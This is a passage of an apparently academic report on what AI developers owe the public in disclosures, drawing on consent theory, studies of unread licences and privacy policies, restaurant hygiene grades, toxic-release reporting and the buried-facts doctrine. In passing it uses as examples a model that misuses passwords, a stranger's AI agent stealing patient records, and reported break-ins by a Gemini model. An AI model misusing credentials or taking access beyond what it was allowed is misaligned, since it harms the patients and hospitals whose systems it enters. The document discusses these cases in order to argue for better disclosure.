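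The letter also leaves out how the 28 cases were distributed across tasks. Because the developer ran each task 20 times, the cases could be spread over many tasks or all come from two, and a statistician would read these results very differently. She can learn which is true only from the deposit, so the letter is a poor replacement for it. The developer should publish the deposit and send the letter as well.

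### Whether anyone could meet the standard

Manson and O'Neill build a new account of consent on the agency model. In their *waiver model*, a patient who consents sets aside particular rights in a controlled way (she lets this surgeon make this cut), which requires successful communication. The philosopher Emma Bullock thinks this improves on the older view of consent as disclosure but shares the faults that Manson and O'Neill find in that view. They object that people who rely on the conduit and container model can rarely achieve what the rules of consent require. Bullock replies that their own theory of communication is too intricate for people to meet the demands of a waiver easily. They also dismiss the usual appeal to patient autonomy as empty, but she argues that the waiver model implicitly depends on it.

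The point about autonomy matters less here, because someone could reject the waiver model and still accept that informing is an act, and because the duty to inform does not rest on autonomy alone. The point about intricacy is harder to dismiss. If a surgeon with one patient can't be confident that she has communicated well, a developer writing for strangers has less reason to be confident.

How much this matters depends on what the norms demand. They can require a speaker to choose words that her audience can follow and to include what matters to them. People who write recipes meet standards like these without any theory of communication. If the norms instead required every reader to grasp every point, nobody could meet them, which is also why a duty to ensure understanding is too strict. Manson and O'Neill also deny that consent can ever be fully specific or fully explicit, or that more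 specific consent is always better. If they are right, a developer needn't pass on everything it knows, and a three-page notice isn't inferior to a 300-page document just because it is shorter.

Scale is a more practical problem, because a company cannot watch the whole public's reactions and answer everyone's questions as a doctor can with a patient. Noema's *The age of the cyber romantics is coming to an end* adds that digital technology lets people spread large amounts of material remotely and anonymously, which makes it hard for readers to tell what kind of speech act they are looking at. A system card is probably part scientific report, part advertisement and part legal compliance.

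But communication can be one-way. The tag on the heater's cord informs people well. A company that uses a tag can't notice when the owner looks confused, so it has to find out about its readers some other way.

A developer also does not have to address everybody at once. The Royal Society contrasts Britain's medicines regulator, which has clear rules on the data it needs before it licenses a clinical trial, with a support group for patients who might take the new drug. Deciding what to give the regulator is easier than deciding what to give the patients, because both sides know what the regulator will do with the data. The Royal Society expects opening data to the public to take far more effort than making them available to specialists. It therefore suggests giving priority to data of real public interest and wants learned societies to help by writing readable accounts.

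The Royal Society also says that the recipient shares responsibility for effective communication. This seems right for a hospital buying a model, since it can tell the developer what it needs to know. It is much less plausible for a patient whose records the model might expose, because she may not know that the hospital uses the model. The developer therefore has to take on more of the responsibility when people are less able to ask.

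### Speaking to an audience in order to steer it

A speaker who adapts her words to an audience can also choose them to get the reaction she wants. Moore (2018) describes the philosopher Stephen John's argument that scientists should "well-lead" lay audiences, the benevolent counterpart of misleading them. John argues that lay people have mistaken beliefs about how science works, so full openness could make them distrust findings that deserve trust. He thinks scientists should lead them to the soundest beliefs available, even if that means hiding uncertainties or claiming more precision than they have.

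This is a bad rule for a company describing its own product, whatever its merits for climate science. The Brooklyn researchers who left out the word "cancer" reasoned in much the same way, even though they weren't selling anything. This is partly why the agency model includes honesty among its norms, but readers can't tell whether a letter is honest. Keeping the deposit public helps because a specialist can compare it with what the developer told the hospital.

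### Nguyen's objection

Nguyen's objection goes further. He thinks that demanding that the public be able to understand expert work can damage that work. He objects to *public transparency*, by which he means opening expert work to assessment by non-experts. It requires experts to justify what they do to people who often cannot follow their real reasons, because those reasons take training to evaluate or come from skilled perception that the experts cannot fully put into words. The pressure to offer reasons that outsiders can follow then distorts what experts say and do.

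O'Neill worried mainly about what experts say, fearing that they would go on working as before and invent reasons for the public. Nguyen calls this *deception* and thinks it is the mildest outcome. Under *limitation*, experts do only what they can justify publicly, and under *guidance*, they start to treat the public reasons as their goals. Members of the US Congress accused the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds theatre, of mishandling money because its productions had sold few tickets. An agency in that position could choose the best plays among those that sell reasonably well, which is limitation, or start choosing plays for their ticket sales, which is guidance. Charities faced similar pressure when Charity Navigator, a watchdog for donors, rated them largely on low overheads. Some cut so much staff and administration that they could no longer work effectively.

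For example, an experienced tester at a frontier developer might read some transcripts and feel that the model is behaving oddly, but be unable to quantify this. If the developer has to defend its release decision to the public, her team may drop the hunch and run a test that produces a clean percentage. That would make their report easier to read, but the model might be more dangerous as a result.

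This is a real drawback, but it doesn't justify leaving documents unintelligible. Nguyen himself says that an economist who dumps spreadsheets on a public server has made them available only in a minimal sense, because the public can't use them to decide anything. His argument is about making experts justify themselves, whereas the letter to the hospital reports what the model did with passwords and doesn't restrict how testers find such things. His argument applies better to safety frameworks, where a developer has to defend its judgments about which risks are acceptable. Having other experts assess those judgments would distort them less than having the public do so, although Nguyen thinks some distortion would remain.

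He also accepts that close monitoring is sometimes justified despite its drawbacks, especially when the stakes are high and the people monitored are likely to be biased. Developers are reasonable candidates for such monitoring because they judge the safety of products they profit from. The public is less suited to doing the monitoring, since on his account it lacks expertise and time.

Nguyen's example from machine learning is COMPAS, a system that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developers had to choose between conceptions of fairness, and he sees little reason to think that people who are good at machine learning are also experts on fairness. He considers transparency particularly justified there because the experts lacked part of the expertise their task required. The same is probably true of the testers with the passwords. They know better than anyone how often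 the model misuses a password, but they have no special knowledge of how much of that risk a hospital should accept on behalf of its patients.

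## Checking whether disclosures are read, understood and used

Evidence about how people read disclosures bears on the duty to inform, because a speaker who learns that people misread her explanation has to change it. Most of this evidence comes from loans, medical consent and software licences. The best-known survey of it, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), found several hundred statutes requiring disclosures in three American states and concluded from other people's studies that mandated disclosure chronically fails.

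### A chain of steps

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, both law professors, think the failure is inherent in mandated disclosure because lawmakers, firms and readers must all succeed in turn. Lawmakers must pick a problem that information can solve and specify what firms have to say. Firms must interpret the rule, gather the facts and present them. Readers must then learn that the information exists, find it, understand it, work out how it applies to them, and act on it. If 70% of the readers who reached each of these five steps completed it, about 17% would complete all five.

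Reported cases show that disclosures can go unread, be hard to understand, or have only a brief effect. American colleges have to give students their annual crime statistics, but a woman who visited dormitories on delivery day found trash cans full of them. In one survey, fewer than 1% of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. On a standard numeracy test of three questions, one of which asks what 1% of 1,000 is, 30% of women with above-average literacy got none right and 16% got all three. After some legislatures required special disclosures about mastectomy, the use of lumpectomy, a less drastic operation, rose by 6 to 13%, but the effect lasted only three to twelve months.

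One of their examples also shows how much they expect of disclosure. Researchers wanted patients to know how health plans paid their doctors, so they posted the information, telephoned people, repeated the main points and gave them short quizzes. The patients learned a lot, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider count this as a disappointment. Bubb (2015) explains in *TMI?*, a review of their later book, that they judge disclosure by whether it equips people to make well-considered decisions. Someone who thinks the duty is to give people a fair opportunity to understand could count the same study as a success, though few firms could afford to copy it.

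### Fifty forms for one house

Even an excellent notice competes with all the others for readers' attention. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) distinguishes *overload*, too much information in one document, from *accumulation*, too many documents. The 2010 paper illustrates accumulation with Chris Consumer, an imaginary man who reads every disclosure he comes across. He reads the sticker on the toaster's cord, and 3,350 words of terms before he looks at the sports scores. Before a flu shot, he reads two pages of risks that, as far as he can tell, don't mention the one thing he was worried about. In the evening, he falls asleep reading the papers for refinancing his house.

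America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned its mortgage form and tested it until it scored well in trials, but that form is only one of at least 50 that a borrower gets at a closing. Bubb quotes Judge Richard Posner, a famous legal scholar, on the papers for his own home loan: "I didn't read, I just signed." Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture that each new rule depletes a little more. No single agency has the authority to reduce the total number of forms.

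I think the accumulation of disclosures is the strongest part of their case, at least for the duty to inform. How much effort one can reasonably ask of a reader depends on how much others ask of her. Ten minutes of reading would be fair if she had only one product, but not if she had two hundred that each asked for the same. An AI developer didn't write its users' mortgage forms, but it knows they have them, and so it has a reason to ask for less of their time.

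### The harms they allege

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think disclosure hurts people. Patients follow their treatment only about half the time, and a doctor who spends time on privacy notices has less time to explain the medication. Collecting statistics for disclosure costs a small trade school nearly as much as a large one, which protects the large one from competition. Everyone pays for the information, but educated people benefit more from it. They cite studies for some of these claims, such as one in which disclosures about used cars did not help poor buyers, but support others mostly by argument.

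Disclosure can protect the firm, and this seems to be the harm most relevant to AI. An American court can strike out an oppressive contract term partly because the seller hid it. A signed form that mentions the term removes that ground, even if the customer never read the form. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) also reports four studies in which clauses that people skipped when signing significantly harmed them later, when they discovered they had been deceived. So disclosing a risk can make an AI developer answerable for it, but can also help the developer blame people it failed to inform.

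### Opening and reading

People's own reports of what they read are not much use. In one survey, 60% of 147 students said they skim or read parts of a standard contract before agreeing to it. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen used browsing records instead. Their 2009 working paper follows a panel of American households through January 2007 as they visited the sites of 66 software companies, which let shoppers open the licence but didn't require them to. Shoppers at the paid-software companies opened a licence on 55 of 120,545 visits, or about one in 2,200. They spent a median of 29 seconds on it, though a typical licence takes eight to ten minutes to read. Stricter definitions of a shopper raised the rate to 0.17% at most. The published version, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), covers 90 companies and also finds that one or two shoppers per thousand open the licence.

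Tracking page visits measures whether people open a disclosure, and time on the page is a rough sign of whether they read it. This method cannot show what they understood, and it misses people who heard about the terms from a friend.

Bakos and colleagues wanted to test the *informed-minority* theory, which holds that a few careful readers protect everybody because a seller with bad terms loses their business. As a simplified example of how many readers this would take, suppose software sells for $100, good terms cost the seller $25 a copy, there are no other costs, and every reader refuses bad terms. With good terms, the seller earns $75 from each shopper. With bad terms, it earns $100 from each shopper who doesn't read and nothing from the rest, so good terms pay only if at least a quarter of shoppers read. (Bakos and colleagues use the price of a year's technical support, roughly $25,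 as a guide to the cost of good terms, though they think it may be too high.) If only one shopper in a thousand reads, good terms pay only if they cost ten cents a copy or less.

Outrageous terms don't seem to attract more readers. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and their employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Almost all participants (98%) missed these clauses, and 74% skipped the privacy policy altogether. Those who opened the policy spent 73 seconds on it, though it should have taken 30 minutes to read. They spent 51 seconds on the terms of service, which should have taken 16 minutes.

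The 543 participants were all undergraduates from one communication class. PCWorld reports that the researchers told them their university was working with NameDrop, which might have reassured them. Their youth probably doesn't explain the result, though. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes a follow-up with 500 people aged 50 and over, in which 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. These experiments measure whether people open a document and notice what is in it, but they don't show whether noticing would have changed anyone's mind about something they really wanted to join.

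### Understanding and choosing

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) found that simplifying a privacy policy made little or no difference to what people understood, what they expected or how much they revealed. This suggests that length and bad writing are not the whole problem with disclosures. The experiment, described in University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, used a fake survey that asked intrusive questions about risky sexual behaviour. Each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. One version followed all the recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and active language, and another followed none. A control group saw a blank screen. The policy said that the researchers would sell the answers and give them to insurance companies, but people were still pleased with it, and the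 control group was satisfied too.

Ben-Shahar had already published a book saying that disclosure doesn't work, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data. This makes it harder to suspect them of reinterpreting the results afterwards, but it doesn't show that they chose a typical setting. Survey respondents may ignore every version of a notice equally, in which case we learn little from the experiment about people who read notices.

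An experiment by Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz comes closer to that. They gave 1,441 Americans excerpts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies and found evidence that people read them closely. Some got an old version that critics had called too vague, and others got a current version that described the same practices explicitly. The wording made no measurable difference, and many participants thought they had authorized practices they considered "highly intrusive" even if the text they had read was vague. Strahilevitz suggests that lawyers go by the words while other people rely on what they already believe about companies. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), which tested contract terms for the British government, cites earlier work in which better presentation did improve comprehension, so neither experiment shows that rewriting is useless in general.

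Disclosure ought to work best in medical research, because an ethics board approves the wording in advance and volunteers have urgent reasons to pay attention. Apparently citing the same survey of cancer patients as Millum and Bromwich, Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that the patients misunderstood their trials despite getting long explanations, thinking about their choices at length, and consulting family or friends and other sources. The survey measured understanding, and everyone in it had already joined a trial, so we can't tell from it how many would have refused if they had understood.

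### What the critics say

Critics of Ben-Shahar and Schneider rarely dispute that people skip or misunderstand disclosures, but they draw different conclusions from it. Radin (2014), in *Dismissing Disclosure?*, points out that legislators often require disclosure because of the fine print firms write when left to themselves. Customers who can't follow the official notice can't follow the firm's terms either, and firms take advantage of this. Radin asks whether people stuck with bad terms would be on their own if legislators gave up on disclosure.

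The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015) calls disclosure a "fig leaf for not regulating". A firm has good reason to work on every clause because it makes thousands of sales, but a customer never has enough reason to study them all. The article proposes that firms shouldn't be able to defend unfair conduct by pointing to disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say something similar at the end of their book, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Under a law that followed this advice, a developer could warn hospitals that its model misuses passwords and still be liable when the model does so.

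Disclosure may also work by changing the firm's behavior instead of the reader's. In an abstract that Sovern quotes, the law professor Richard Craswell distinguishes *static* disclosures, which help people choose among existing products, from *dynamic* ones, which give sellers a reason to make better products. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants seem to have led the restaurants to clean up. Bubb concludes that regulators should test which disclosures work, without a presumption either way. That seems right, but a regulator would first have to decide what each disclosure is supposed to do.

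### Disclosure as a form of respect

*Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, questions whether mandated disclosure has failed. Schneider had described some of its supporters as believing that firms must inform people out of respect for their autonomy, whatever this costs and whether or not it improves their decisions. If those supporters are right, a disclosure that nobody reads has still done what it should. The evidence about licences and consent forms would then show only that disclosure fails by Ben-Shahar and Schneider's standard, which they would have to defend.

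This point is fair about the word "failure", but much less convincing for a duty that exists because the other party doesn't know something. If the heater company sends every owner its engineers' full test report and expects nobody to get through it, the owners will know no more than before, and the reason for telling them will be as strong as ever. Giving an owner facts in a form she can't use to judge anything also does little to respect her judgment.

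Some disclosures meet the duty even when they go unread, such as a short tag that an owner cuts off the cord without a glance. Why people don't read a document therefore matters more than how many don't. A NameDrop user would have needed about 46 minutes to read both documents before joining a social network, which is too much to ask. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also found that information overload predicted who would not read the terms, so at least some non-readers were probably not just indifferent. But their participants also described the policies as a nuisance, and some might have skipped even a single clear page.

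### Finding out about system cards

These studies cover licences, privacy policies, loans and medicine, so they support only a guess about AI documents. Buyers don't have to go past a system card to complete a purchase, as they do with a licence, so most people who open one have presumably gone looking for it. A system card could therefore be read by a smaller share of the people concerned than a licence is, but more carefully.

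A developer could check whether people read its disclosures by using its own website records, much as Bakos and colleagues used browsing data. The number of readers would mean little without the number of people the disclosure is meant to inform. If 50,000 people opened a system card for a model with 500 million users, that would be one user in 10,000. This ratio also leaves out everyone who is exposed to the model without using it. They would not appear in the developer's records, so somebody would have to survey them.

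Surveys of public awareness can overstate how well disclosure works. If a pollster asked people whether they had heard about the break-ins by Google's Gemini model, the answers would mostly measure the reach of newspapers, since Google confirmed the episode only after a reporter asked. Some people would also say yes to seem well informed, just as students claim to read contracts. The pollster could estimate how many by asking about an incident that never happened, and could test those who said yes with a factual question, such as how the model got in. If nearly everyone knew about the break-ins, Google might have little left to tell them, but it could hardly take credit for informing them or rely on reporters to find the next incident.

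Disclosure might still protect some people even if very few read it. In the software example, the seller cares about the readers' share of its sales, and one hospital chain can spend as much as thousands of individual subscribers. If a few large customers read the system card and refuse to buy a model that misuses passwords, the developer has a reason to fix it, and its other customers benefit without reading anything. But those large customers will mostly press for fixes that protect themselves. A stranger's agent could steal a patient's records, but the patient isn't paying for the model, so the developer loses no sale by leaving that risk alone.

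## Judging whether anyone can act on the information

A reader can understand a fact and still be unable to act on it. A hospital patient who learns that a stranger's AI agent might steal her records, for example, may not be able to do anything about it. To make a fact usable, a developer also has to find someone whose decision it could change. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil study how this happens in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book about American disclosure laws. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's chain of steps ends when the reader acts, but Fung, Graham and Weil also ask whether the firm then changes its behavior.

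### Targeted transparency

**Targeted transparency** laws require companies or other organizations to give a broad audience standardized, comparable facts about specific products or practices to achieve a public purpose. *Full Disclosure* distinguishes targeted transparency from warnings and right-to-know laws. Warnings tell people what to do without giving the facts behind the advice, as the tag on the heater's cord does. Right-to-know laws, such as the Freedom of Information Act, open up records as an end in itself. Targeted transparency is meant to influence particular choices but leaves people to make their own judgments.

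The audience for a disclosure matters as much as the facts in it. Early American factory laws made employers record injury rates, but only for the government to read. No federal rule made employers tell workers about dangerous chemicals in the workplace until 1983.

A system card resembles a right-to-know document. It contains many facts, but nobody has settled which decisions they should inform, and two developers can measure the same danger in such different ways that a buyer cannot compare their results.

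### The action cycle

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe an "action cycle" that a disclosure has to complete before it can achieve its purpose. Los Angeles County, which makes restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, is their simplest example:

1. Users notice the information. A diner sees a C in the window.
2. It enters a decision they already make. She is at the door, choosing where to eat.
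3. Their choices change. She goes to the restaurant next door, which has an A.
4. The discloser notices. The manager sees that he is losing customers and works out why.
5. The discloser responds in the intended direction. He cleans the kitchen.

The manager could also respond to the C by cutting his prices. The grade would then have had an *effect*, because it changed what he did, but Fung and colleagues would not call it *effective*, because the food would be no safer.

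Researchers at the Transparency Policy Project conclude from eight American disclosure systems that information generally works only when it becomes part of the routines of both the people who use it and the firms that disclose it. It has to reach users at a time, in a place and in a format that fit how they already make choices. The project applies similar conditions to firms, whose managers must care about customers' reactions, receive them through their usual channels and understand them.

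Laws on hospital errors show what happens when these conditions aren't met. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Fung and colleagues judged that state laws requiring hospitals to disclose these errors had not worked, even though the information mattered greatly to patients. Telling an error from an unavoidable complication can take an expert investigation, and often few people are present to see it. Patients choose hospitals on the advice of doctors and relatives, and many arrive unexpectedly at whichever one is near and covered by their insurance. Most of this applies to frontier models too, since interpreting their failures takes expertise and people may be exposed to them through an employer or a hospital they didn't choose.

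Users can also act on information for their own purposes. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of nutrition labels, which legislators introduced to reduce heart disease and cancer. Many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they checked the calories and often did little about saturated fat.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted for cards showing each restaurant's inspection grade, which took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited the restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the results.

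In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspection results with confidential sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, but inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions and estimated that the cards reduced those for foodborne illness by 20%.

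Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that in 61% of the debates they identified over whether to adopt restaurant grading, officials or commentators had cited this estimate. The researchers had themselves accepted it for three years while working on food safety, and re-examined it only when planning a trial of grading in Seattle.

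They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California shortly before the cards arrived. The outbreak seems to have come mainly from one egg ranch. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak ended and egg producers adopted stricter precautions. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by about 41% in Orange County, which had no grade cards.

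Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grading in 1998. They found the same benefit there, even though those counties had no grade cards, so the cards can't have caused it.

The analysis also contained a statistical mistake. Jin and Leslie had used admissions for other digestive disorders as a comparison, since restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect conditions such as ulcers. But their model assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. Ho and colleagues removed this assumption and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison. They found that foodborne admissions had fallen by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the comparison area, and other digestive admissions had risen by 8 or 9% in both, so almost none of the change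 in Los Angeles could be attributed to the grade cards.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles still fell markedly compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, but suggested that the cards may have had benefits outside Los Angeles County. This is possible, but it would be strange for the cards to help Orange County twice as much as the county that used them. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones.

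Even after the re-examination, the cards may have improved health. Los Angeles had only about 213 salmonella admissions a year, so one outbreak can hide a real improvement. In their working paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader say that even better-designed analyses of these data would miss a substantial effect. They also did not challenge the findings on revenue and inspection scores. So there is decent evidence that diners responded to the grades and that restaurants got better scores, but little evidence that fewer people fell ill.

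Diners outside Los Angeles also seem to respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, reports that posting the scores on Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got an alert became less likely to get another.

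Finding out whether an AI disclosure law prevents harm would be even harder. People everywhere use the same few models, so there may be no place unaffected by the law to use as a comparison.

### Toxic releases

The US Toxics Release Inventory makes factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. People who live beside a factory can't respond as a diner does, by choosing another restaurant, because moving house is expensive and they may never buy what the factory makes. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, say that disclosure about pollution relies on more collective responses, often through third parties. Environmental groups, for instance, rank polluters, though their aims may differ from those of the residents they speak for.

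Some chemical companies also cut their pollution before the press or the public reacted to the figures, and Weil and colleagues mention that water agencies have done something similar. Managers who expect embarrassment can act without waiting for the first four steps of the cycle. An AI developer might likewise fix a problem because it would look bad in the system card, even if few people would read the card.

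Fung and colleagues conclude that the inventory led manufacturers to reduce their total releases. But they add that some may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, while others made only "paper" changes to their definitions or methods of estimation. For example, a factory might report 100 tonnes one year and 60 the next after eliminating 20 tonnes, replacing 10 with an unlisted solvent, and cutting 10 from its figures by changing how it estimates leaks. Its reported releases would fall by 40%, but its actual releases would fall by only 20%, and its neighbours could be worse off if the new solvent is toxic enough.

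A developer could lower its published rate without changing the model's behavior by no longer counting a stolen password as "used" unless the login succeeds. It could also focus on the dangers it has to report and neglect the others. Weil and colleagues describe this risk in hospitals. When hospitals have to disclose only some aspects of patient safety, they may let unreported dangers grow or discourage high-risk patients from coming.

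### Who could use facts about frontier AI

The table applies the cycle to six possible users of information about frontier AI. The entries are inferences from how these users already make decisions, not evidence that they behave as the table describes.

| User | Decision | Fact that would alter it | Response it could force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Whether to let an AI assistant read her email or make payments | How often the model does things its user didn't ask for | Safer default settings, if enough customers restrict it or leave |
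| Business customer | Whether to buy a model, and which systems to connect it to | Whether the model misuses passwords with its safeguards on | A fix before the sale, or a promise of one in the contract |
| Insurer | Whether to cover losses caused by AI, and at what price | How often incidents happen, what they cost, and whether one fault could hit many customers at once | Limits on the model's access, as a condition of cheaper cover |
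| Investor | Whether to buy or sell shares, and how to vote on directors | An incident likely to lead to lawsuits or a delayed release | More attention to safety from the board |
| Legislator | Whether to require tests, set limits or prohibit a use | How often tests before release have missed a dangerous ability | A legal duty to test further, delay a release or withdraw a model |
| Voter | Which candidate to support | Whether the law lets a developer release a model that failed its own safety tests, and what each candidate would do about it | A change in the law, by way of the legislature |

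Business customers probably have the best chance of completing the cycle, because a developer will notice when a hospital refuses to sign a contract and can ask why.

Insurers can turn a fact into a price, which saves their customers from having to interpret it. *Full Disclosure* describes how this works in American workers' compensation. Employers with worse injury records pay higher premiums, which act as a kind of tax on injuries. But the book also raises the question of how to set the premium for a very small employer, whose injury rate may vary by chance from year to year. Catastrophes caused by AI would pose a more extreme version of this problem. An insurer could use past claims to estimate the cost of stolen passwords, but not the chance of an attack with an AI-designed virus.

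Investors read disclosures attentively, and Fung and colleagues note that companies watch investors' reactions closely because share prices reflect them quickly. The difficulty, as with the dieters, is their goals. An investor may sell if a dangerous ability is likely to bring lawsuits, but she could also take a report that a model is extremely good at hacking as a sign that the company is ahead of its rivals. The disclosure would then influence the company, possibly in the wrong direction.

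### When choosing another product doesn't help

A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can eat elsewhere and avoid that kitchen's salmonella. But if a company discloses in a system card that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a customer who cancels her subscription in response is as exposed as she was before, because the danger comes from what someone else might do with the model. People who have never used AI are exposed too.

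The information can reach both of them and still fail at the third step, because neither has a choice that would make her safer. According to an article in Boston Review, a common feature of successful transparency is that the information relates to "real choices people can actually make". Customers could boycott the developer out of concern for others, but each would give up something useful for a tiny effect on the developer's revenue. Customers who want the model for an attack would be the hardest to persuade.

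Targeted transparency leaves the acceptable level of risk to what *Full Disclosure* calls "thousands of individual choices". This is reasonable when the people choosing are the people at risk, but with a catastrophic risk, each customer's choice affects everyone, including those who would have chosen differently. Weil and colleagues recommend looking for another policy when a risk has no agreed measure or can't be communicated clearly. They also suggest a ban may be better when people would respond differently and an unacceptable hazard would remain, as with mercury in food.

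The cycle also depends on repetition. A restaurant manager can lose customers for a few months, clean the kitchen and win them back. After a large enough catastrophe, repeating the cycle might not help.

### Votes, laws and procurement

One could reply that disclosure about catastrophic AI risk only has to inform votes, laws and public purchasing, because societies deal with such risks through those decisions rather than through individual choices. For example, people aren't expected to protect themselves from a nuclear accident by changing their electricity supplier.

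Mortgage lending supports this reply. Since 1975 American banks have had to disclose information about their lending, which came to include borrowers' race, gender, income and neighbourhood. An applicant whose bank turned her down could do little with the figures. But as Fung and colleagues describe, the early data suggested discrimination, and Congress allowed regulators to consider a bank's lending record when deciding whether to approve a merger. Banks that wanted to merge then had a reason to care about the figures, even if no borrower read them.

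Disclosure can still be useful when an exposed person can't choose another product, but that inability changes what the developer should disclose and to whom. A legislator deciding whether to require outside testing gains little from one model's score on one test. She needs comparable figures from several companies on how often their tests have missed something, and she needs them while the bill can still be amended. A government department buying a model needs much the same facts as the hospital, but it is spending public money and can write protection for bystanders into the contract.

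Collective decisions have their own weaknesses. In an earlier paper, Fung, Graham and colleagues (2003) observe that the benefits of disclosure are often spread thinly across people who are "rarely organized" to defend it, while the organizations that have to disclose may see it as a threat to their reputation or markets. A handful of AI companies can each pay someone to follow a bill, but few of the people exposed to their models will know it exists. Voters also choose between candidates on many issues at once, so there is a break at the fourth step: a legislator who loses her seat may never learn whether AI had anything to do with it.

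Many people exposed to AI risk cannot vote in the place that regulates the developer. A nurse in Nairobi has no vote in California, though a virus released there could reach her. Her government could restrict the sale of a model in Kenya, but it could do little about how the developer tests the model or who can use it elsewhere.

The reply also shows only that somebody can use the information, whereas a developer owes the duty to inform to each person it exposes. Briefing a legislative committee doesn't tell the patient or the nurse anything. They are still owed the information even if they can't avoid the risk, because they can object to it, and they can't press a representative about something they have never heard of. Telling them does have a real drawback. *Full Disclosure* quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that disclosures about risk can alarm people "without giving them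 any useful information at all". A notice for them would therefore be more useful if it named the body that decides whether the risk is acceptable and explained how to reach it.

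## Making important facts easy to find in long documents

A hospital manager can refuse to buy a model because it misuses passwords only if she finds the sentence disclosing that it does. A developer can publish that sentence, write nothing false, and still make her very unlikely to find it. American courts have dealt with this problem since at least the 1970s, because companies must tell shareholders things they would often prefer shareholders not to notice. Most of the useful cases and statistics therefore come from securities law.

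### How a published fact can stay hidden

Readers can miss an important fact in a long document even when nobody meant to hide it. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a model the frontier developer Anthropic released in May 2025, is 120 pages long. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, notes that this is nearly three times the length of the card for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Placement matters too. In a 1971 case, a company sent its shareholders a 200-page statement about a proposed merger. On page 2, in bold type, it printed an adviser's opinion that the deal was fair, but it left the directors' conflicts of interest to appendices near the end.

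General wording also hides facts. The National Law Review reports that the share of companies disclosing AI-related risks in their public filings rose from 12% to 72% in two years. But a company can write that AI "may produce unexpected results" whether or not its own system failed last month, so a shareholder learns little from it. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to define which AI incidents matter enough to report. Examples include systematic model failures and errors that force a company to compensate or help many customers.

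A company can also make a fact hard to find by splitting it across documents. *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (Greco, 2017) describes a merger in which shareholders could not see how much a financial adviser stood to earn from financing the deal. One document listed $14.025 million in financing fees. The company had mentioned about 100 pages into another document, filed months earlier, that the adviser's affiliate was providing 40% of the loan. The defendants argued that shareholders could multiply the two figures to get about $5.6 million. The court blocked the merger vote because it expected such facts "in plain English in one place".

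### The buried-facts doctrine

That court was applying the **buried-facts doctrine**, under which a company has not adequately disclosed a fact if it presents the fact in a way that conceals or obscures it. In *Werner v. Werner* (2001), Judge Rosenn cites the 200-page merger statement and says that the doctrine covers facts hidden in a very long document and facts released in pieces. In *Irving Kas, et al., Appellants v. Financial General Bankshares, Inc., et al* (1986), Judge Wald asks whether a reasonable shareholder might fail to realise what the scattered pieces mean when taken together.

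Kas, a bank shareholder, complained that a merger statement had spread two directors' ties to the buyers over several pages and put some of those ties in annexes. He lost because anyone who read the main text would have known that the directors were very close to the buyers, and the annexes added only a few job titles. A company can therefore leave details in an appendix if readers already have the gist.

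A disclosure can be adequate even in a very long document. Two weeks before the decision about the adviser's fee, the same Delaware court accepted a disclosure that Goldman Sachs had made in a 319-page filing. Greco thinks the decisions are consistent. The 319-page filing was a standard list of Goldman's shareholdings, so shareholders could reasonably be expected to look there for Goldman's stake in a company. The stake also created no serious conflict. By contrast, shareholders had no reason to look for an adviser's fee in the middle of an old filing about something else.

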